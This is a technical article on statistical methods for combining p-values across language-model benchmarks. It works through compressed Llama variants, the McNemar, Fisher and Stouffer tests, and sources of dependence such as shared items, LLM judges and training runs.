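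A developer can also shift weight toward benchmarks where it expects its model to do well by running more items on them. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 2 points above the reference value on one benchmark and 2 points below it on another, with both rates near 50%. With 1,000 items on each, the expected z-scores cancel and Stouffer's method indicates an improvement 5% of the time. If the developer runs 9,000 items on the first benchmark and 1,000 on the second, this rate rises to 94% with square-root weights.

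*ProMoral-Bench* uses Stouffer's method across models partly to stop models with larger evaluation budgets from dominating the combined p-value. Equal weights only partly prevent this, because more items also make the z-score larger. In the example with 9,000 items, a test with equal weights would still show an improvement 56% of the time. It is safer if someone, preferably not the developer, fixes both the number of items and the weights before testing.

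This objection matters less if the benchmarks all measure one underlying difference, because extra items on any benchmark then improve the estimate of that difference. It is serious when an improvement on one benchmark does not make up for a decline on another.

### Pooling tests across tables of data

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, used Stouffer's method to test whether language models classify table rows better when the prompt includes labelled examples. In one dataset, each row describes a patient and the model predicts whether that patient has diabetes. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For each dataset, they compared prompts with and without examples using DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs from the same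 rows. They then combined the p-values across datasets.

Part of the study used 35 artificial datasets, five at each of seven levels of difficulty. In the combined tests, gains were consistent and significant only at the easiest level. Adding 16 examples raised the average AUC of the model Qwen3-14B from 0.60 to 0.75 at that level and from 0.56 to 0.58 at the next. Five datasets may be too few to detect a gain of 0.02, so the results at the harder levels are weak evidence that examples do not help there.

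Grushina and colleagues call the p-values "not independent estimates" because they all concern the same effect. Sharing a true effect would not invalidate Stouffer's method, which requires only that the chance errors in different datasets are unrelated. The direction of the tests is a bigger concern. Grushina and colleagues do not say whether the p-values were one-sided, and if they combined two-sided p-values directly, significant losses would have counted as gains. They also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. If they did this before testing, a model that improved from 0.40 to 0.60 would have shown no gain.

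They do not mention weights either. Their 24 main real-world datasets have between 51 and 2,584 rows, so weighting by the square root of the number of rows would have given the largest dataset about seven times the weight of the smallest. Equal weights may still be reasonable if the goal is to represent different kinds of table.

A significant combined result would show that examples help on at least some of these datasets, but not that they help on average across tables in general. Suppose the true effects vary across datasets around an average of zero, so that the expected z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of Z is then 2 instead of 1, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects 12% of the time, however many datasets there are. In simulations by Dowding and Haufe with effects that varied between people, Stouffer's method and other tests that ignored this variation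 had false alarm rates two to five times the intended 5%.

A t-test that treated each person's average effect as one observation kept the rate at 5%. Grushina and colleagues took a similar approach to test whether models given no examples do better than guessing. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, and counted each of the 24 datasets as one observation.

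## A worked example on six benchmarks

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and then need to know whether it has become less accurate. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested 13 compressed variants of four models on six benchmarks. They published the counts of losses and gains on each benchmark, so anyone can repeat their tests or try other methods on the same data.

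The six benchmarks come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models run by the company Hugging Face. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as using a given keyword. MATH has competition problems, MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten options, and MuSR has long puzzles such as murder mysteries. The benchmarks range from 541 to 12,032 items and total 25,282. Each answer is either right or wrong, so an evaluator can also count correct answers across all the items and compare that result with the combined p-values.

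### The three combined tests

Kübler and colleagues compared the original model with the compressed one on each benchmark, using the exact one-sided McNemar test. The global null is that the two models are equally accurate on every benchmark, and the alternative is that the compressed model is less accurate on at least one. They tested the global null in three ways.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains across the suite and applies one McNemar test to the totals. Every flip counts equally, so benchmarks with many flips dominate, and gains on one benchmark offset losses on another.

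The max-drop test looks for the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a decline. It calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) on each benchmark, where b is the number of losses and c is the number of gains, and keeps the largest value. To get the p-value, it simulates the losses on each benchmark, as described earlier for discrete p-values, and finds the share of simulated suites whose largest value is at least as large as the real one. The paper's main text reverses this inequality, but the algorithm in its appendix is correct. The published algorithm does not count the real result as one of the draws, which is why the paper reports max-drop p-values of exactly zero for three variants.

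The max-drop test resembles Tippett's method, which rejects the global null if any separate test is significant after correction for the number of tests (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016, *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*). The third test, Fisher's method, uses the six separate McNemar p-values.

### Controls that should not raise an alarm

Kübler and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with four changes that in theory cannot affect its accuracy. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change a model's answer even without random sampling.

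| Change | Items that flipped | Pooled | Max drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Different serving software | 2.8% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.4% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Older type of processor | 2.7% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

None of the tests flagged any of the four controls. This is only weak evidence that the tests' false alarm rates are low, because a test with a 20% false alarm rate would flag none of four independent controls 41% of the time. These four are also not independent, because they share a baseline run. Simulations by Kübler and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They simulated 1,000 suites for each number of benchmarks, and all three tests had false alarm rates of about 5% or less.

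The experiment also included a control on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using two benchmarks and 24 runs per question. The tests detected no decline in a rerun. Cutting the model's context limit from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered its accuracy by 7 points, and all three tests detected the decline.

In the first row of the table, where Kübler and colleagues ran the same command again, four of the six benchmarks had no flips, so each of those four has a p-value of 1. Fisher's method on all six p-values would give more than 0.999. The published 0.87 matches Fisher's method on the other two benchmarks alone, so their software apparently leaves out benchmarks without flips. Leaving them out is valid because the McNemar test treats the number of flips as fixed and uses only their direction. It would also prevent the infinite z-scores that make Stouffer's method fail.

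### An 8-bit cache

As it writes, a language model caches intermediate results for the earlier text so it does not have to recalculate them. One variant of Llama-3.1 8B stored this cache with 8 bits per number instead of 16, and used 8-bit numbers in the calculations that read from it. Its accuracy over all items fell from 42.4% to 41.7%. The p-values and z-scores in the table are calculated from the published losses and gains.

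| Benchmark | Items | Losses | Gains | One-sided p-value | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| IFEval | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0.56 | −0.15 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | 0.00019 | 3.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | 0.0020 | 2.88 |
| MuSR | 756 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | −0.83 |

Pooling the benchmarks gives 1,241 losses in 2,283 flips, compared with about 1,142 expected by chance. For Fisher's method, the values of −ln p add up to 17.6, of which MATH contributes 8.6 and MMLU-Pro 6.2. Fisher's statistic is twice the sum, 35.1, with 12 degrees of freedom. Kübler and colleagues did not use Stouffer's method, so the Stouffer results below are new calculations from their counts.

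| Method | Combined p-value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.000017 | Published |
| Stouffer, weighted by √flips | 0.00003 | Calculated from the counts |
| Stouffer, weighted by √items | 0.0001 | Calculated from the counts |
| Fisher | 0.00044 | Published |
| Max drop | 0.00093 | Published |
| Stouffer, equal weights | 0.007 | Calculated from the counts |

All six methods reject the global null at the 0.05 level, but their largest p-value is about 400 times their smallest. In Stouffer's method with equal weights, the six z-scores sum to 5.99, and dividing by √6 gives 2.45. GPQA, IFEval and MuSR get half the total weight, although they have only 132 flips between them.

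Weighting by the square root of the number of flips almost reproduces the pooled test. A benchmark's z-score is roughly (b − c)/√(b + c), so multiplying it by √(b + c) gives roughly b − c, its net losses, and the weighted sum is close to the net losses across the whole suite. The evaluator learns the number of flips only after running the models, but these weights do not bias the test, because under the null hypothesis each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, however many there are.

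When weights are based on the number of items, items that never flip add weight without adding evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, to find items that always gave the same result. Removing those items cut the benchmark from 12,032 items to 6,807 but kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache. This would lower the benchmark's weight by about 25% under √items, but only about 6% under √flips.

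The number of flips alone is a poor sign of damage. Kübler and colleagues compare their tests with a rule of thumb from earlier work that treats flips on 5% or more of items as a sign of degradation. The 8-bit cache caused flips on 9.0% of items. Another variant, which stored the model's weights and intermediate values in an 8-bit format, had flips on 8.7%, but these were almost evenly split between 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains.

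Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) found that this 8-bit format was "effectively lossless" for Llama-3.1 models. Kübler and colleagues tested four variants that used it, and none of their tests was significant at the 0.05 level. But the standard error of the accuracy difference ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 points, and at 0.17 the pooled test would miss a true decline of 0.3 points nearly half the time.

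### A variant on which the methods disagree

The w8a16 variant of Llama-3.1 8B stores weights as 8-bit integers and intermediate values in 16 bits. Its overall accuracy was 0.11 points below the original's.

| Benchmark | Losses | Gains | One-sided p-value | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 79 | 83 | 0.65 | −0.39 |
| GPQA | 17 | 4 | 0.0036 | 2.69 |
| IFEval | 30 | 26 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 0.091 | 1.34 |
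| MMLU-Pro | 138 | 163 | 0.93 | −1.50 |
| MuSR | 10 | 3 | 0.046 | 1.68 |

Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.013 and the max-drop test gives 0.014, but the pooled test gives 0.21. Stouffer's method, again calculated from the counts, gives about 0.04 with equal weights, 0.25 with weights of √flips and 0.38 with weights of √items.

Most of the disagreement comes from GPQA. It contributes 5.6 of the 12.7 in Fisher's sum of −ln p, and without it Fisher's p-value would be 0.17. In the pooled test, GPQA accounts for only 21 of the 1,126 flips, and the 25 net gains on MMLU-Pro more than offset its 13 net losses, so the test gives little evidence of an overall decline. Fisher's method also gives a smaller p-value than Stouffer's, as it did for the earlier suite with one strong result.

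The GPQA result itself may also be unreliable, because some questions seem to have been counted more than once. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) reports that the leaderboard includes three subsets of GPQA, and *USA* (2026) describes these as nested, with 546, 448 and 198 questions. These sizes add up to 1,192, the number of GPQA items in the published results, which suggests that Kübler and colleagues used all three subsets. If so, the 1,192 items include only 546 different questions, of which 250 appear twice and 198 appear three times.

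A single changed answer could then count as two or three flips. The published counts do not show how often this happened. If the 17 losses and 4 gains came from about 8 separate losses and 2 separate gains, the p-value for GPQA would be 0.055 and Fisher's method would give about 0.07, but the pooled result would barely change.

A decline in the total can also hide real improvements. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of the base Llama-3.1 8B model with many of its weights removed. It had 422 net losses on MMLU-Pro and 316 on MATH, and every combined test strongly rejected the null hypothesis. Yet it had 61 net gains on MuSR, where a one-sided test for improvement gives a p-value of about 0.000006.

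### Splitting and merging benchmarks

BBH counts as one benchmark in these tests, but Hugging Face lists 24 subtasks for it, including sports questions, geometric shapes and logical deduction. MuSR has three subtasks. An evaluator could reasonably calculate a p-value for each subtask instead, and Fisher's method would then give a different combined p-value.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 losses and 40 gains, and the evaluator splits it into four subtasks with 25 flips each. The table shows two ways the losses could be distributed across the subtasks.

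| Losses and gains | Pooled | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark: 60 and 40 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Evenly split: 15 and 10 on each subtask | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| Concentrated: 22 and 3, 12 and 13, 13 and 12, 13 and 12 | 0.028 | 0.004 |

The pooled test uses only the totals, so moving the boundaries between benchmarks cannot change its result. Fisher's method takes the logarithm, a nonlinear function, of each subtask's p-value before adding, so its result depends on the grouping. If the decline is spread evenly across four subtasks, each provides only weak evidence, and the four weak results count for less in total than one moderate result based on the same flips. If the decline is concentrated in one subtask, splitting the benchmark isolates that subtask. The max-drop test and Stouffer's method with equal weights also depend on the grouping.

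Merging benchmarks can matter just as much. GPQA and MMLU-Pro both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, so someone might treat them as one benchmark. For w8a16, this would combine 17 losses and 4 gains with 138 losses and 163 gains, raising Fisher's p-value from 0.013 to 0.15.

No statistical rule determines the right grouping. If the evaluator suspects that a change could damage one kind of task and leave others intact, it makes sense to compute separate p-values for those tasks. The evaluator has to choose the grouping before seeing which subtasks declined, because there are far more ways to group a suite than combination rules.

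### How well each test detects a decline

Kübler and colleagues simulated suites of 1 to 20 benchmarks, with flips on 10% of items. In one scenario, true accuracy declined by 0.4 points on every benchmark (52% of flips were losses). In the other, it declined by 1.6 points on one benchmark (58% of flips were losses) and did not change on the rest.

The pooled test detected the even decline most often, and the max-drop test was best at detecting damage to a single benchmark. Fisher's method ranked between them in both scenarios. An approximate calculation for ten benchmarks of 5,250 items each, the average size in the simulations, indicates how large these differences are at the 0.05 level.

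| Test | Small decline on all ten | Larger decline on one |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90% | 31% |
| Fisher | 85% | 69% |
| Max drop | 40% | 87% |

Fisher's method loses little power in the first scenario and is not the least powerful method in either, so it is a sensible choice for an evaluator who does not know what form a fault would take. Adding unaffected benchmarks reduces the pooled test's power especially sharply. In the second scenario, its power falls from about 98% when the suite contains only the damaged benchmark to about 21% when it also contains 19 others.

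The simulated benchmarks were independent, and every real change was a decline. Compression can also produce real gains, as on MuSR in the example above, and such gains would further reduce the power of the pooled test.

### Rejecting when any of the three rejects

Kübler and colleagues propose flagging a model when any of the three tests rejects. This covers both even and concentrated declines, but running three tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the rule's rate can be as high as 15%. The true rate should be lower because the three tests use the same flips and often agree. In the simulations it was usually below 15%, but Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not keep the rate at 5%.

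An evaluator who wants a 5% false positive rate can require at least one of the three p-values to be no more than 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. The w8a16 variant still passes, with 0.013 from Fisher's method, but Llama-3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache does not. Its accuracy fell by 0.29 points, and its p-values were 0.025 (pooled), 0.046 (max drop) and 0.076 (Fisher). According to the paper's abstract, its tests can confidently attribute declines of 0.3% to real degradation, and this variant is the paper's main example. Multiplying the variant's smallest p-value by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.075, so the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

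Simulation offers a less conservative correction. The evaluator calculates all three p-values for each simulated suite, keeps the smallest, and checks how often it is at least as small as the smallest p-value from the real suite. This accounts for the overlap between the tests. Fang and colleagues likewise propose an ensemble of two complementary combination rules that returns one p-value.

Choosing a single method after seeing the results is harder to correct, because readers do not know how many methods the evaluator tried. For w8a16, an evaluator who wanted to show a decline could report Fisher's p-value of 0.013, and another who wanted to defend the model could report 0.38 from a weighted Stouffer test. Both would be using a respectable method and calculating it correctly. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy complain that the choice of combination method often appears arbitrary, even when researchers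 did the separate tests with great care. The evaluator should specify the combination rule, weights and grouping before running the models.

### One flag among many variants

Six of the 13 compressed variants have pooled p-values below 0.0001. One of these, a 4-bit version of the 70B model, lost 39 points of accuracy, which Kübler and colleagues traced to an apparent bug in the serving software. The test had therefore detected a fault in the system, but not necessarily in the compression. The evidence is much weaker for the other seven variants, though two of them, w8a16 and the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, have at least one p-value below 0.05.

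Two flags among seven variants could easily be chance. If all seven were harmless and the tests were independent, a single test at the 5% level would have a 30% chance of flagging at least one. With the any-of-three rule at its maximum false alarm rate of 15%, that chance would be 68%. These figures are only approximate, because variants of the same model share a baseline run and so their tests are not independent.

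Holm's method can correct for testing 13 variants. Applied to their Fisher p-values, it rejects the null hypothesis for the six clear cases. The next smallest p-value, 0.013 for w8a16, is above the threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.0071, so the method stops there. The pooled p-values give the same six rejections.

The result of such a correction depends on which tests the evaluator counts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give in when users challenge their answers, applied Holm's method to three groupings of its tests. A result with a p-value of 0.0059 was significant when the correction covered only the primary hypotheses, but not when it covered every comparison in the paper. *evalci* recommends correcting for every comparison performed, including unreported ones. Even if the correction covered only the six compressed variants of Llama-3.1 8B, w8a16's Fisher p-value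 of 0.0133 would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.0125.

A test on new items is a better way to follow up a borderline flag than another analysis of the old ones. Kübler and colleagues happened to run one in their TruthfulQA experiment, which used questions from outside the six-benchmark suite. A variant labelled "w816", presumably the same model, averaged 58.2%, compared with 59.2% for the original. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014, which makes it more likely that this compression really did make the model's answers worse.

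## How benchmark p-values become dependent

The combined p-values for the compressed models were calculated as if the six benchmarks were independent. P-values are positively dependent if they tend to be small or large together even when every null hypothesis is true, and Fisher's and Stouffer's methods then usually reject too often. Whether this happens in a given suite depends on which random errors its benchmarks share, and leaderboard correlations are a poor guide to those shared errors.

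### Correlation across models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) did a similar analysis of frontier models and found a figure of 79.4%. These correlations across models do not imply that p-values from the benchmarks are strongly dependent when the test concerns one fixed model.

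*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a single-factor model of benchmark results that shows why. Simplified to whole benchmarks, it is

score of model i on benchmark k = λₖgᵢ + εᵢₖ

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, λₖ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and εᵢₖ is random error. Benchmark scores rise and fall together across models because g varies from model to model, but for a single model g is constant and only the errors vary. If two benchmarks use separate items and their errors are unrelated, the model's p-values are independent, even if the benchmarks' scores are strongly correlated across a leaderboard.

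An evaluator who confuses the two kinds of correlation can lose most of a test's power. If an improvement gives each of ten independent benchmarks an expected z-score of 1, Stouffer's method detects it 94% of the time at the 0.05 level. If the evaluator mistakenly adjusts for a correlation of 0.75 taken from a leaderboard, the detection rate falls to 8%.

### What counts as random

The errors that matter are those that would change if someone repeated the whole test, and which ones would change depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore data noise, but most evaluators want to generalise to similar questions, so they have to include it.

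| Claim | What would vary in a repeat | What can make the p-values dependent |
|---|---|---|
| The model does better on these exact questions | Answers | Reusing answers |
| The model does better on questions of this kind | Items and answers | Reusing items or answers |
| The model's answers are better, whoever judges them | Items, answers and judges | Using one judge throughout |
| A training method produces better models | Items, answers and training runs | Testing the same few runs on every benchmark |
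| The model stands out from past models | The model itself | General ability |

The last row is the exception to the argument about leaderboards. Suppose each p-value is the share of past models that scored at least as high as the new one. The null hypothesis is then that the new model is an ordinary draw from the population of past models. A draw with high general ability would have a small p-value on every benchmark, so the correlation between benchmark scores across models does make the p-values dependent.

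Some choices, such as the temperature setting and the scoring method, stay fixed throughout an evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends averaging results over several such settings or reporting how much the results change between them.

### Shared items and answers

If two benchmarks have n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, the covariance between their total scores comes only from the shared items. With equal item variances and the same answers used for both benchmarks, the correlation between the two z-scores is

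r = m / √(n₁n₂)

Shared questions can make benchmark results highly correlated. GPQA has three nested subsets, with 546, 448 and 198 questions, and treating them as three benchmarks would give pairwise correlations of 0.91, 0.67 and 0.60. Geneticists have the same problem when several tests share a control group. *Combining controls can improve power in two-stage association studies* (2017) notes that the resulting correlation under the null can be estimated from the sample sizes.

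Generating new answers for each test weakens the dependence. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions in MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half that from prediction noise, so data noise makes up less than a fifth of the total variance. If an evaluator ran the whole comparison twice with new answers, the two z-scores would have a correlation below 0.2, compared with 1 if the evaluator reused the answers. With new answers, the correlation would be zero if the claim concerned only those 500 questions.

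Metrics calculated from the same answers share both kinds of noise. The correlation between their z-scores equals the correlation between the metrics across individual items, so adding items does not reduce it. Alves and Yu (2014), in *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values*, make a similar point about applying several analysis methods to one dataset. In their simulations, even weakly correlated p-values could make the combined p-value inaccurate if the combining method assumed independence.

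### Judges and reference samples

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) breaks a judged score into effects for the system, the item, the judge and the interactions between them. The interaction between judge and system is a particular judge's tendency to favour or mark down a particular system. Adding judges, rather than items, can reduce this error. If one judge scores every benchmark in a suite, the same tendency can shift all the p-values.

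Suppose one judge scores four benchmarks with 1,000 answers each, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The judge over- or underrates the model by an amount that varies between judges with a standard deviation of only 0.05 points. If the evaluator ignores this error, Stouffer's method has a false alarm rate of about 21%. With 10,000 answers per benchmark, the rate rises to 39% because the calculated standard errors shrink while the judge's error stays the same size. The error also makes the separate p-values invalid, so dependence is not the only problem.

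Judge effects can be large in practice. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that, in its default setting, differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. All of that variance remains when a model's score is compared with a fixed limit, but some of it cancels when two models are compared, because a judge that is equally generous to both does not change the difference between their scores.

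Evaluators can correct a judge's scores using a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled. They use it to estimate how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. If they reuse one calibration set across benchmarks, an error in either rate moves all the corrected scores in the same direction, which makes the scores dependent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that confidence intervals have to account for this dependence, and that the errors grow as J shrinks, where J is the sum of the two rates minus 1.

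Reusing a calibration set can also cause bias. On biology questions, Fiedler estimated that the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In this subject, a comparison with shared calibration gave a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence. Accounting for correlation between p-values would not correct this bias.

Reusing a reference sample has a similar effect. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* combined analyses that all used the same normal breast tissue data, and acknowledges that this made the p-values correlated and inflated Fisher's statistic.

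Suppose the same ten experts answer every benchmark in an AI suite to provide human reference scores. If the panel happens to be weak, every human score is too low and the model looks better on every benchmark. When the panel's shared error has the same variance as the remaining error in each comparison, the z-scores have a correlation of 0.5. Using the same fixed baseline model throughout doesn't cause this correlation by itself, because the model's random errors are independent across benchmarks if it answers separate items on each one.

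### Training runs

A claim about a training method needs evidence from more than one trained model, because two runs of the same method usually start from different random numbers, set by a seed, and produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance.

Variation between runs on one benchmark does not show that the p-values from several benchmarks are dependent. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers 60,000 times at each of four training lengths and split the test images into two halves. After 64 passes through the training data, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores came from luck on particular images rather than from better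 models. After short training, the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. Jordan's figures imply a correlation between the halves of roughly 0.7 after 4 passes and 0.03 after 64.

Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable or when the test data differed from the training data. Both could apply to language models, whose benchmarks often differ from most of their training text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five small model sizes and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss. The dependence from training runs may therefore be slight in most cases and severe when a run goes wrong. Three runs per method are too few to establish this.

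### The effect on Stouffer's method

Suppose k z-scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is the k separate variances plus a covariance of r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Stouffer's method divides the sum by √k, which divides the variance by k:

Var(Z) = [k + k(k − 1)r] / k = 1 + (k − 1)r

If the z-scores from k benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of r, the variance of Stouffer's Z under the null hypothesis is 1 + (k − 1)r. For two tests, this is 1 + r, which agrees with *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024). If the correlations differ between pairs, r is their average. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 4.3 instead of 1. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when Z reaches 1.645, but this is now only 1.645/√4.3, or 0.79, standard deviations above zero, so the false alarm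 rate is about 21% instead of 5%.

With r = 0.3, the false alarm rate rises from 12% for four benchmarks to 30% for 30, and it approaches 50% as more are added. The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds. With 12 benchmarks and the same correlation, a combined p-value of 0.001 or less would occur about 7% of the time under the global null, almost 70 times as often as it should. In the GPQA example, the average correlation of 0.72 raises the false alarm rate to 15% with only three subsets.

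Unequal weights reduce the inflation somewhat. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) gives Joachim Hartung's weighted version of the variance, which replaces k in the formula above with (Σw)²/Σw². This quantity equals k when the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. This reduction may help explain why Alves and Yu got more accurate results from weighted methods than from unweighted methods, even though they chose the weights at random.

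### The effect on Fisher's method

Fisher's statistic X is the sum of −2 ln p across the k benchmarks. Its mean is 2k even if the terms are dependent, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Its variance is 4k plus twice the sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms, as Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) explain in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*.

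For one-sided p-values from normal test statistics with a correlation of 0.3, each pair of terms in X has a covariance of about 1.04. Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairs, so the variance of X rises from 48 to about 186. The mean stays at 24, but X now exceeds the usual 5% threshold of 36.4 about 17% of the time.

The table shows both methods for 12 benchmarks at a nominal level of 5%. The Fisher rates for correlations between 0 and 1 are approximate.

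| Correlation, r | Stouffer: variance multiplied by | Stouffer: false alarms | Fisher: variance multiplied by | Fisher: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 13% | 1.9 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 21% | 3.9 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 26% | 6.0 | 19% |
| 1 | 12 | 32% | 12 | 22% |

In the last row, the evaluator has in effect counted one p-value 12 times. Stouffer's method then rejects whenever that p-value is below about 0.32, and Fisher's whenever it is below 0.22.

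Cinar and Viechtbauer found the same pattern with correlations from real genetic data. They simulated 1,000 datasets with no real effect for each of 30,910 genes. Both methods rejected too often, particularly when the correlations within a gene were strong, while the Bonferroni rule became more conservative.

Their p-values were two-sided, which usually makes the dependence weaker, because a two-sided p-value depends only on the size of a z-score, not its sign. With r = 0.3, the covariance in Fisher's method is at most 0.36, compared with 1.04 for one-sided p-values, and the false alarm rate for 12 benchmarks is about 11%. But negative correlations also raise the false alarm rate when p-values are two-sided, whereas with one-sided p-values they lower the variance and make both methods conservative.

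### Twelve tasks and six training runs

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) got the direction of this effect wrong in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. One of these changes, QK-Norm, rescales two of the quantities that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word. They trained six models with 1.2 billion parameters each, three with QK-Norm and three baselines without it, and tested them all on 12 tasks.

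One paper compared QK-Norm with a baseline on 12 tasks, using a one-sided Welch's t-test on three QK-Norm scores and three baseline scores for each task. QK-Norm had the higher average on nine tasks. Combining the 12 p-values with Stouffer's method gave Z = 2.68 and a p-value of 0.0037. Positive correlation between tasks makes this calculated p-value too small, but the paper described the method as "conservative under positively-correlated tasks" and concluded that the p-value was an upper bound.

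The training runs count as random because the claim is about a design, and all 12 tests use the same six runs. If the three baseline runs were unlucky on every task, all 12 p-values would tend to be too small. With an assumed average correlation of 0.3, Z would shrink to 2.68/√4.3, or 1.29, and the p-value would be about 0.10. The p-value would stay below 0.05 only if the average correlation were less than about 0.15.

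Zhao and colleagues do not report the correlation, and it may well be lower than 0.3. When they retrained the baseline on different hardware, scores on individual tasks changed by between −0.021 and +0.029, but the average changed by only 0.0001. Uncorrelated changes of that size would typically move the average by about 0.0035. Two baseline seeds typically differ by about 0.003 in average score, which is close to what uncorrelated tasks would produce. One retraining and three seeds are limited evidence, but they show no sign of a strong positive correlation.

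Their separate test on the average score does not assume that the tasks are independent. They averaged the 12 tasks for each training run, then compared the three QK-Norm averages with the three baseline averages. A run that happens to score high on several tasks also has a higher average, so the variation between runs already reflects any correlation between tasks. This test gave t = 4.39 and a p-value of 0.015, which appears to be two-sided. The one-sided equivalent is about 0.0075, twice the p-value from Stouffer's method.

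The evidence for QK-Norm therefore does not depend on the mistaken claim, though a t-test with three runs in each group relies heavily on the averages being roughly normal. The Stouffer test uses the same six runs as the test on the average, although Zhao and colleagues present its result as "independent evidence". The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the seeds changed the order of the training data. If the seeds did not change it, neither test accounts for the variation that a different order would cause.

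## Combining p-values that are dependent

An evaluator can handle dependent p-values by merging related results before testing, calibrating the combined test on the raw scores, correcting the test for an estimated correlation, or using a rule that stays valid when the dependence is unknown. It makes sense to try these in order, because the later methods need less data but usually have less power or rely on rougher approximations. An evaluator who ran the suite has the score on every item, so merging or calibrating is often enough.

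### Merging results from the same items

If a suite contains the same questions more than once, the simplest solution is to keep one copy. For the nested GPQA subsets, that means using the full set of 546 questions and dropping the other two.

When several metrics score the same answers, the evaluator can average the metrics for each item and run a single test. The software by Ackerman and colleagues at IBM does this automatically. It standardizes each metric using its mean and standard deviation over all the systems in the comparison, and reverses the sign of any metric on which lower is better. It then averages the metrics to give each system one score per item, and a paired t-test can compare any two systems.

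Suppose two metrics each give a z-score of 2, and the differences between two models have a correlation of 0.8 across the two metrics. Stouffer's method, which assumes independence, gives a combined p-value of 0.002. A test on the averaged metrics gives 0.018. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the correlation for this second test, because the variation in the averages already reflects it.

Merging changes the hypothesis, however. It is now about whether one system is better on the average of the metrics, so a gain on one metric can hide a loss on another. The result also depends slightly on which other systems are in the comparison, because they affect the standard deviations.

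Separate data sets contain different items, so the evaluator can't average their scores item by item. Ackerman and colleagues instead combine the data sets' p-values using the harmonic mean (the number of p-values divided by the sum of their reciprocals), adjusted for the total number of tests. They prefer it to Stouffer's method partly because it avoids the problem with p-values of 1.

They tried the software on published CrossCodeEval results for 15 language models. In this benchmark, models fill in missing code in C#, Java, Python and TypeScript. They first merged three metrics within each programming language: the similarity of the generated text to the real code, and the precision and recall of identifiers such as variable names. They then combined the results across the four languages. All 105 pairs of models differed significantly. The top six models were the same as in a ranking by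 simple averages, but Stable Code 3B moved up from sixth to fourth.

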